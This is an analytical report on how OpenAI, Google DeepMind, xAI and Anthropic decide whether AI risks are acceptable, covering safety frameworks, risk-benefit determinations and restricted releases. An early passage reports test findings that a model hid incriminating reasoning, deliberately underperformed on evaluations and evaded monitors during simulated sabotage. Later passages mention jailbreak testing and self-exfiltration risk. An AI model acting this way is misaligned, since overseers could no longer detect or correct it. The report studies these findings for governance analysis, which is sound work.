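OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models being monitored. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls this "a fifth of the machine", which somewhat overstates it, since the percentage does not apply to everything OpenAI runs and varies a lot between tasks. Still, few published figures are as informative about what a developer was willing to give up for a safeguard.

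Some of the evidence pointed the other way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to reveal anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage. This made the monitors, OpenAI's second layer of defence against a misbehaving model, less reliable. OpenAI replies that the testers had told the model to evade them, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. This is a reasonable answer if Astra behaves in real use as it does in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a note added six days after the release, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

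OpenAI covers the decision itself in one sentence of the 1 September announcement, where it writes that it believes the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In the announcement and the safety overview, OpenAI doesn't estimate the remaining probability of severe harm or explain which results would have been insufficient. An outsider can follow most of the path from the evidence to the decision, but can't tell whether OpenAI would have released a version of Astra that refused 80% of the jailbreak requests, or one that attacked the infrastructure in 5% of the simulations.

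OpenAI discusses benefits in these documents as a reason to widen access. It admits that the safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this includes work by businesses and public agencies to fix their own vulnerabilities. OpenAI plans to recalibrate the safeguards and give more defenders access over time. It also staged the general release. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to follow within days. Benefits therefore influenced who could use which abilities and when, but OpenAI did not cite them as a reason to accept a higher risk.

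### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google DeepMind builds its framework around critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without additional safeguards. In version 3.0, from September 2025, a model reached the level for weapons if it could give people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means the test counts only the harm the model adds, and "expected" means it considers probability as well as severity, but the definition gives no figure for either.

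Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps this basic structure. According to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the main changes were adding tracked capability levels alongside the critical ones, merging the risks of misalignment with those of automated AI research, and raising the security standard for misuse risks to cover threats from insiders and from well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups.

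The company tests its models for early signs that they are nearing a critical level. If a model reaches one, its developers add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. According to Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), three Google executives who introduced version 3.0, the company reviews the safety case before an external launch, and the case must show how risks have been reduced to manageable levels. They extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, because these models could do harm without being released to customers. They also promised "explicit determinations of risk acceptability".

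A reviewer can challenge a particular step in a safety case, which is a clear advantage over a general verdict that safeguards are sufficient. Suppose a company argues that a novice needs 50 answers to make a weapon, that its filters block 99% of such questions, and that it bans an account after three attempts. A reviewer who knows how easily people open new accounts can reject the last step and ask for a better one. But the format doesn't set the standard that the whole argument has to meet. "Manageable" and "acceptable" leave open how much risk is allowed, just as "sufficiently" does, and Google DeepMind has not given a number either.

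According to the analysis of version 3.1, the new version is an improvement, but its governance section is thin and the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Limited accountability matters more for a safety case than for most documents, because most of a safety case's value comes from letting other people look for weak steps in its argument.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. If OpenAI adds this documentation requirement to its next framework, it will have to justify its decisions during training as well as before release.

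Google DeepMind has been vaguer than OpenAI about how competitors' behavior could affect its safeguards. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, warned that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless other developers adopt them too, and that its own adoption might depend on whether they did. For example, expensive security at Google achieves less if a spy can steal an equally capable model from a careless rival. OpenAI made a similar argument but attached conditions, including that it publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards at least as strong as the rival's. Google DeepMind set neither condition, so it could have lowered a safeguard without telling anyone.

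When Google DeepMind announced the first version of its framework in May 2024, it also acknowledged that stronger safeguards might slow innovation and make capabilities less widely available, and said it aimed to weigh overall benefits against risks. That aim appeared in the announcement, but the review has no step for this weighing. In version 3.1, the company writes that the framework "enables Google's AI innovation and deployment". Benefits probably enter its decision implicitly, through the word "acceptable".

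### xAI's pass marks

xAI went further than either company in putting numbers on its decision. In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) promised "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures" for two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. A critical post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes the two criteria for deployment. For malicious use, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. For loss of control, it had to be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict what it believes when put under pressure.

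An outsider can check such a criterion far more easily than a judgement that safeguards are sufficient, but neither figure measures risk. Suppose a model answers a random 1 in 20 of the restricted questions it receives, and someone needs ten separate answers to build a weapon. If they ask each question once, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 1 in 10 trillion. If they can ask each question 50 times in different words, and each attempt has an independent 1 in 20 chance, they have a 92% chance of getting any given answer and a 45% chance of getting all ten, even though the model's score is the same.

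Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse some questions however people phrase them. The second figure is therefore probably too high. Even the right figure would only be the chance that one determined person gets the information. A risk estimate also depends on how many such people there are, how many of them the company bans first, how many can do the laboratory work, and how many people would die if they succeeded. If a developer has ten times as many malicious users next year, the risk from misuse rises roughly tenfold while the test score stays the same.

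The score also depends on how testers phrase their requests. The same newsletter post notes that xAI did not specify whether the limit of 1 in 20 applied with or without jailbreaks. A model could refuse 99% of plain requests but comply with half of the disguised ones. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes a test closer to a real attack, in which the attacker gets a set number of attempts and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This test measures the safeguard better, but it still doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe.

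The limit on dishonesty is less directly related to any disaster. A model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass, but nobody has shown that such a model is unlikely to escape control, or that one that lied in 51% is likely to. In the December 2025 version of its framework, xAI (2025) separated a model's behaviour from the scenarios in which it could do harm. Better hacking skills, for instance, make a rogue AI more dangerous but hardly affect the risk of bioterrorism. To infer a level of risk from a test score, xAI would have to estimate how much each behaviour contributes to each scenario.

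The post calls the thresholds nearly meaningless because meeting them is little evidence of safety. This is a fair criticism of what passing shows, but failing is more informative. When xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, it wrote that the model's MASK results raised no serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The post objects that the criterion contained no exception for particular uses. If the framework had required a "sufficiently" honest model instead of setting a numerical threshold, nobody could have shown that xAI was departing from it.

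xAI also named benefits. In the August 2025 framework it noted that the expected benefits of a model might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. Its example was a model with a high risk of cyber misuse that helps defenders more than attackers, or otherwise reduces the number of catastrophes. In that example the benefit is itself a reduction in risk, which even a strict reading of the EU Code would allow a developer to count. The general statement is broader and could cover scientific or commercial benefits too. It also weakens the pass marks, because a model that fails one might still go ahead if xAI thinks it useful enough, and xAI set no figure for how useful it would have to be.

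These pass marks date from August 2025, and xAI has revised its framework at least twice since, so they may no longer apply. In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) promises a full assessment of systemic risk at least once a year, with smaller evaluations in between when certain events trigger them. It expects to make significant changes as its models become more capable.

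## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Risk Reports

Anthropic now publishes a comparison of benefits and risks similar to the one Microsoft makes in an unpublished internal recommendation. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the catastrophic risks. Before adopting this rule in February 2026, Anthropic had promised to keep risks below an acceptable level and to pause training if it could not secure a dangerous model.

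### The promise to pause in version 2.2

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards and counted the risk as acceptable once the corresponding set was in place. It did not define "acceptable" numerically.

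One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that reached it needed safeguards that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and stop most non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it). If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

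Under the policy, if the safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve a temporary measure that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If no such measure existed, Anthropic would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It also promised not to train another model of comparable or greater capability in the meantime, and to pause if a model already in training reached that level.

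This pause mainly protected against theft of the model, because a footnote let Anthropic resume training once the ASL-3 security measures were in place, even if the safeguards against misuse were not ready.

Anthropic said that it had "weighed the risks and benefits of frontier model development" when developing its standards. After that, it had to decide only whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. This is close to the approach Koessler and colleagues describe. Benefits could still influence the choice between equally safe temporary measures, because Anthropic promised to pick the one that disrupted customers least.

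### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Anthropic (2026) calls version 3.0 of the policy, dated 24 February 2026, a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic made four smaller revisions by July. In early December, it still listed version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as the latest.

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic aims to ensure that, from the perspective of the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". The company no longer promises to keep its own risk below an acceptable level.

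Anthropic's reason is a collective-action problem. The total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of AI development, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This could leave the world less safe than if that developer had continued. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

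The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
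| Substitutes for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Apply similar protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups |
| Could carry out sabotage in a high-stakes setting, such as an AI company | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
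| Automates or dramatically accelerates research in key fields, including AI | Log and analyse all critical AI development, and run ambitious security research | Make a strong argument that no user, thief, insider or model is likely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee it. The gap between what it recommends and what it plans to do itself is widest for automated research, where the recommendation covers users backed by leading states and insiders up to and including the company's chief executive. Anthropic's own plan there is a list of projects, and it writes that it cannot unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. Its public Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out more detailed goals, which Anthropic says it will grade itself against but describes as "not hard commitments".

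### Objections to the collective-action argument

Like marginal-risk arguments generally, this one is weaker for loss of control than for misuse, because a developer that stops removes the risk that its own models will escape.

Suppose there are three frontier developers. Two are careless, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe by losing control of a model. The third is careful and has half that chance. The combined chance is about 2.5 in 10,000 per year. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, it falls to 2 in 10,000. Anthropic's argument succeeds only if stopping would increase the risk from each of the other two by more than a quarter.

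That is possible. Rivals might have been copying the careful developer's safeguards, or governments might have been relying on its evidence to write regulations. But nobody seems to have measured such effects, and there is also an effect in the other direction. Anthropic admits in its February *Risk Report* (2026) that it may be speeding up its competitors. They can train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, which breaks its terms of service, or work out its methods, and its commercial success attracts investment to the whole industry. Anthropic says it is not obvious whether this acceleration raises or lowers the overall risk. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and it may bring advanced AI before computing hardware is plentiful enough to make progress even faster.

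The argument also assumes that a developer cannot stop for long without falling behind. Events in 2026 suggest that developers can at least pause briefly without doing so. OpenAI halted some of its frontier training for two weeks in the summer, and in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) remarks drily that "we did not lose to China". Anthropic postponed a training run in the autumn. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

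These pauses also count in Anthropic's favour, because they show that it will still stop when no rule forces it to. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and it can pause a model's general release while continuing to use the model internally. None of these cases shows what would happen to a developer that stopped for a year, which is the sort of sacrifice Anthropic is worried about.

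The most prominent criticism came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that led a public statement on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. In the organisation's newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) count more than 1,000 signatories, including winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause.

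A company can consistently warn about a race while taking part in it if it believes that the race is dangerous and that leaving would make it worse. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all do, nobody stops. Anthropic acknowledges this problem when it writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers. Staying in the race is also what investors would want anyway. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. This financial incentive is a good reason to ask for better evidence than Anthropic has given, though it doesn't refute the argument.

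The timing of the change is harder to judge. It is better for a company to abandon a promise well before it has to act on it than when that moment arrives, but the moment may have been close. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic acknowledged that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. The higher threshold, which a model would reach if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, required security against theft by states. As thezvi points out, Anthropic still treated attacks by states as out of scope in August. If version 2.2 had stayed in force, Anthropic might soon have had to choose between much better security and a pause.

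### The risk-benefit determination

Each Risk Report covers all the models Anthropic has released, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. For each kind of threat, Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and discusses whether it has crossed the thresholds in the table and is meeting its own recommendations. It then assesses the overall risk.

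Anthropic promises that its risk-benefit determination will explain "whether, and if so why" it believes the benefits justify the risks it has identified. The policy gives no method for comparing the two, and does not define which benefits count, who has to receive them or how soon. It also doesn't specify what Anthropic must do if it concludes that the benefits fall short, although a company that published such a conclusion would find it very hard to carry on as before.

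This approach weighs risk against benefits without setting an upper limit on risk. The hypothetical release from the earlier sections passes easily because its benefits are fifty times the expected loss. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to hold back the same model if its safeguards fell short of the required standard, whatever the benefits.

The new rule is in tension with Anthropic's promise in Seoul to stop if it could not keep risk below an intolerable level. Version 3.4 has capability thresholds, but crossing one leads to more analysis and safeguards, and Anthropic does not name a level of remaining risk at which it would stop regardless of benefits and competitors. Anthropic could reconcile the policy with its promise by publishing such a level.

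Anthropic also does not have to make this determination for each release. If it releases a significantly more capable model between two Risk Reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require the analysis to discuss benefits. A model could therefore be in use for months before Anthropic explains why its benefits justify its risks.

Another limitation is Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The four capabilities in the table don't include cyberattacks or mass manipulation, which Anthropic deals with in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Anthropic's *voluntary commitments*, that framework also covers sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

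Anthropic keeps the two documents apart because it does not want to expand the Responsible Scaling Policy to meet every legal obligation. It may also need two tests, because if the stricter reading of the EU Code is right, it could not reuse its risk-benefit determination to justify a model to the AI Office. It would need acceptance criteria based on risk alone, at least for the four risks that every signatory has to assess.

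### Extra requirements when the case rests on marginal risk

Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. Its February report defined absolute risk in an unusual way, as the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If Anthropic's models carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe and there were five frontier developers, the absolute risk would be about 1 in 20,000. This measure is demanding because a company cannot look good merely by being one small contributor among several.

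However, a high absolute risk does not stop Anthropic from going ahead. If it determines that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it justifies its decision partly by how little its own systems add, Anthropic has to address four more topics in the Risk Report:

- how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how this comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
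- the benefits, "if any", of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including its ability to contribute to safety research and policy;
- what it has done to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage suitable regulation.

The last item follows from the collective-action argument. A company that says it can't stop alone should be trying to create the conditions under which everyone could stop. If it had done little to support regulation, outsiders would have reason to doubt that the collective problem was its real motive. The item on benefits repeats questions that the ordinary determination should already have addressed, but it requires Anthropic to consider whether to keep its existing models at all, as well as whether to build better ones.

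Anthropic decides when these requirements apply, and "high" has no definition. Suppose its assessors put the chance of catastrophe from the whole industry at 1 in 1,000 per year and call it "moderate". Anthropic would not have to analyse competitors or describe any advocacy, even though the expected loss would be $10 billion a year if a catastrophe cost $10 trillion.

Normally, Anthropic's own experts draft the Risk Report and collect internal criticism. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide on any plans for development or deployment. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its public mission. Version 2.2 required the two executives to share a deployment decision with both "before moving forward", but version 3.4 only requires them to do so promptly after approving the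 report.

If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. This is a real check, since either could refuse. But if Anthropic relies "partly" on marginal risk and it doesn't play a major role, the report needs four additional passages of analysis but not the extra approval. The executives could describe a borderline case this way and approve the report themselves.

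### Commitments that depend on competitors

In Appendix A, Anthropic describes three situations in which its competitors' position or conduct would require it to do more. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

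Doubling the pace means achieving two years of progress in one. If a normal year's improvements in hardware and methods are equivalent to having nine times as much computing power, a year at double the pace is equivalent to having 81 times as much. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that only the overall pace matters. If AI makes researchers much faster but other obstacles slow them down by the same amount, the model has not crossed the threshold.

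In the first situation, Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic then requires "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", and will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

In the second case, all competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk. Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay development and deployment until it does.

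In the third situation, which can apply to any model, a competitor introduces a safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's and that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. For example, the competitor might find a cheap filter that blocks twice as many attempts to get help with a weapon. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but will not necessarily delay anything.

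Neither commitment to delay applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is probably when the danger is greatest. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and two rivals are a few weeks behind, one of them careful and the other with almost no safeguards. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't far enough ahead, and the second doesn't apply because one rival is careless. This follows from the collective-action argument, but it means that the least careful company at the frontier can determine whether Anthropic is bound.

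Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence about its competitors before its commitments become stricter, whereas OpenAI needs firm evidence about a rival before it may relax its safeguards. When nobody knows what a rival is doing, Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay, while OpenAI must keep its stricter rule. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the situations in its policy applies.

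In the summer of 2026, an analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) considered Anthropic "essentially in the lead right now". But the first commitment applies only if Anthropic also has a highly capable model, and it did not think it had one. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but that Anthropic did not think it was twice as fast yet. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

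Since April 2026 the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This does not replace the old commitment, because Anthropic could consider a pause every time and still decide against it.

### The first determination, February 2026

The first Risk Report, from February 2026, mainly covers Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models, and the risk that they would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new kinds of weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It rated the risk from automated research as "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that this last rating depended mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic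 employees.

The chapter on benefits takes up about four of the report's 102 pages. Anthropic considers only its own impact beyond that of the rest of the industry and leaves out the benefits of AI in general. This approach excludes anything customers could get equally well from a competitor, so it resembles the most natural reading of Microsoft's "marginal benefits".

Anthropic claims three kinds of impact. It puts extra effort into especially beneficial uses, such as by offering non-profit organisations discounts of 70–75% and building tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous four weeks. It also develops safety practices, makes them practical enough for a competitive company to use, and hopes that other developers will copy them. Finally, it informs the public and advises governments about what AI can do, and it thinks that building some of the leading models gives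 it credibility in this work.

Anthropic gives its determination in one short paragraph. It repeats that the risks are low, but adds that it may be accelerating the industry in ways that are difficult to analyse. It concludes that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to carry out potentially beneficial activities. It does not estimate the size of the benefits or compare them with any particular risk.

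All three kinds of impact depend on Anthropic remaining at the frontier, so Anthropic can attribute some of the benefit to almost any model that keeps it competitive. If one of ten models accounted for most of the risk and hardly any of the benefit, the company as a whole could still pass the test. A more informative determination would compare Anthropic's risks and benefits with and without the riskiest model. Version 3.4 calls for Anthropic to assess each model or group of similar models, but in February Anthropic judged its activities as a whole.

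Anthropic also counts its position at the frontier as a benefit because it lets the company reduce risks, including those from a race that the company itself may be speeding up. This could be right, since an activity can add some risk and still do more good than harm. As evidence, Anthropic can point to safety methods that others have adopted and a California law it supported, but nobody knows how much either has reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

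Anthropic adds that it does not aim to stay at the frontier "at all costs". It also writes twice that the discussion of benefits may become "more load-bearing" if risks rise, and that it may then go into more detail. Keeping the discussion short was reasonable in February. If the risks really are very low, even modest benefits can justify them, and a long chapter on benefits would add little.

If a future assessment finds a high risk, Anthropic will have to decide how much the model's benefits are worth when it already has the model and wants to keep it. Risk managers write acceptance criteria in advance to avoid deciding in that position. Anthropic could still set such criteria by stating now how large a benefit would justify a "moderate" or "high" risk, or what evidence would convince it that the benefits were too small.

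### The second determination, August 2026

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. The report raises the rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Its argument has eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

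The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought these arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating. It chose the higher rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, and senior people inside the company argued on both sides. The change is a sensible use of a safety margin, but it also shows how much the ratings depend on judgement, since the same arguments could have supported either one.

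Anthropic also corrected its earlier report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on them. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic reviewed the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it still raised its rating of the weapons risk from its models in February from "very low" to "low".

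The February determination included little about benefits and relied almost entirely on the risks being low, so it depends heavily on the risk ratings being right. Anthropic had judged the risks to be low without considering the feedback platforms. It deserves credit for publishing the mistake, and a one-step correction would probably not have changed the result. But it also wrote that the discovery makes other unknown problems of this kind more likely.

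In May 2026, between the two reports, Anthropic revised its policy's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant groups, and now covers only those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic believes its models may already give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. thezvi considers the new wording a reasonable description of the main danger, but worries that it ignores others. He also argues that companies should need much stronger reasons to loosen a limit when a model is about to cross it.

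Anthropic again concluded that the benefits of its work outweigh its risks. According to thezvi, the benefits chapter had grown to include the company's handling of Mythos Preview, its refusal to allow some uses of its models in surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for several state laws, its work on the effects of AI on jobs, and the information it publishes about its own failures. He finds some merit in several of these claims, but objects that Anthropic "cannot be objective about this" and thinks much depends on how the company behaves in future.

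An interested party can still make a sound argument, but the objection about objectivity means that Anthropic needs to give readers enough information to reach their own conclusion. That includes how much weight it gives to each benefit and which benefits it would lose by holding back a particular model.

A system that Anthropic calls Model 2 makes the second question more pressing. Axios reports that the company uses it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but has no plans to release it. Outsiders therefore bear part of the risk if someone steals Model 2 or it behaves dangerously, but they can benefit only indirectly, through what Anthropic does with the faster progress. The case for Model 2 is much weaker if Anthropic uses most of that progress to build more capable models than if it uses it for safety research.

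Between February and August, Anthropic raised one risk rating, corrected another and found a serious failure in its safeguards, but it still concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. That conclusion may well be correct, because a low risk can be worth taking. But Anthropic has not indicated what risk rating would reverse it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company could fail this test.

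Anthropic seems not to have published a third Risk Report as of early December 2026. It has until mid-February 2027 to do so under the policy's six-month limit.

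## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. On 7 April 2026, between its two Risk Reports, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It instead gave access to selected organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how companies had previously released their proprietary frontier models.

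### Defenders first

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic restricted the release because it judged that Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, so defenders would have only a temporary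 head start. It hoped to release models this capable to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Willison (2026), a software developer, agreed with the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

On the same day, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the model's overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating covers only harm that the model might cause on its own initiative, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company. It excludes deliberate misuse, which was the main reason for the restriction. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model, but also much more capable than earlier models and more often left to work alone. Anthropic had also found errors in its own training, monitoring and security, and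 wrote that this standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

Anthropic left the risks from external use out of that assessment because few outsiders could use Mythos Preview. The restriction did not reduce the risk from Anthropic's own use of the model, which was already heavy and included coding and generating data.

The April announcement describes dangers and benefits but does not weigh them against each other or against the results of a general release. Its only large figure is a rough estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. Preventing 1% of that would save $5 billion a year, but Anthropic did not estimate what percentage Project Glasswing would prevent. The *Alignment Risk Update* draws a conclusion only about risk. The August Risk Report comes closest to a comparison. In it, Anthropic counted its handling of Mythos Preview among the benefits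 of its work and judged that work as a whole.

### Wider access and the release of Fable 5

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to checking and fixing them fast enough. Anthropic still withheld models of this class from the public, saying that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

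On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also predicts that many other companies will have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) puts the new total at about 200 and reports that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations.

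In the same post, Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to develop" the safeguards it needed for a general release. Seven days later, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards as "robust enough for a general release".

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same new model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities, and send them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has no cyber safeguards. Anthropic had therefore moved from restricting the whole model to restricting particular abilities.

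The evidence for the safeguards was fairly good. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a method that makes a model behave as though it had no safeguards) and did not find one, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic admits that it probably can't prevent every such jailbreak and aims to make them slow and costly. Anthropic may still have been finishing these tests on 2 June, but it did not publish in advance what results would be good enough, so outsiders cannot tell which result changed its mind.

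Anthropic was more specific about benefits this time. It reported that Mythos 5 had made parts of its drug-design work about ten times faster, and that Fable 5 had finished in a day a job that would have taken a team at the payments company Stripe over two months. It wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". The safeguards interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions on average but redirect most questions about biology and chemistry. Most customers got the model earlier, but scientists in those fields got a worse product. A developer can make this trade-off between two groups of beneficiaries without accepting more risk.

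The general release added some risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still rates alignment risk as "very low" but notes new ways the model could cause harm, such as by undermining research at another AI company or decisions inside a government. It also concludes that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. Preventing this depends largely on the systems that redirect requests.

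Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from both models. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access for all customers to ensure compliance. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions about who may use such models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic had introduced updated versions of both models by early September. In October, Anthropic replaced its single group of partners with three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply.

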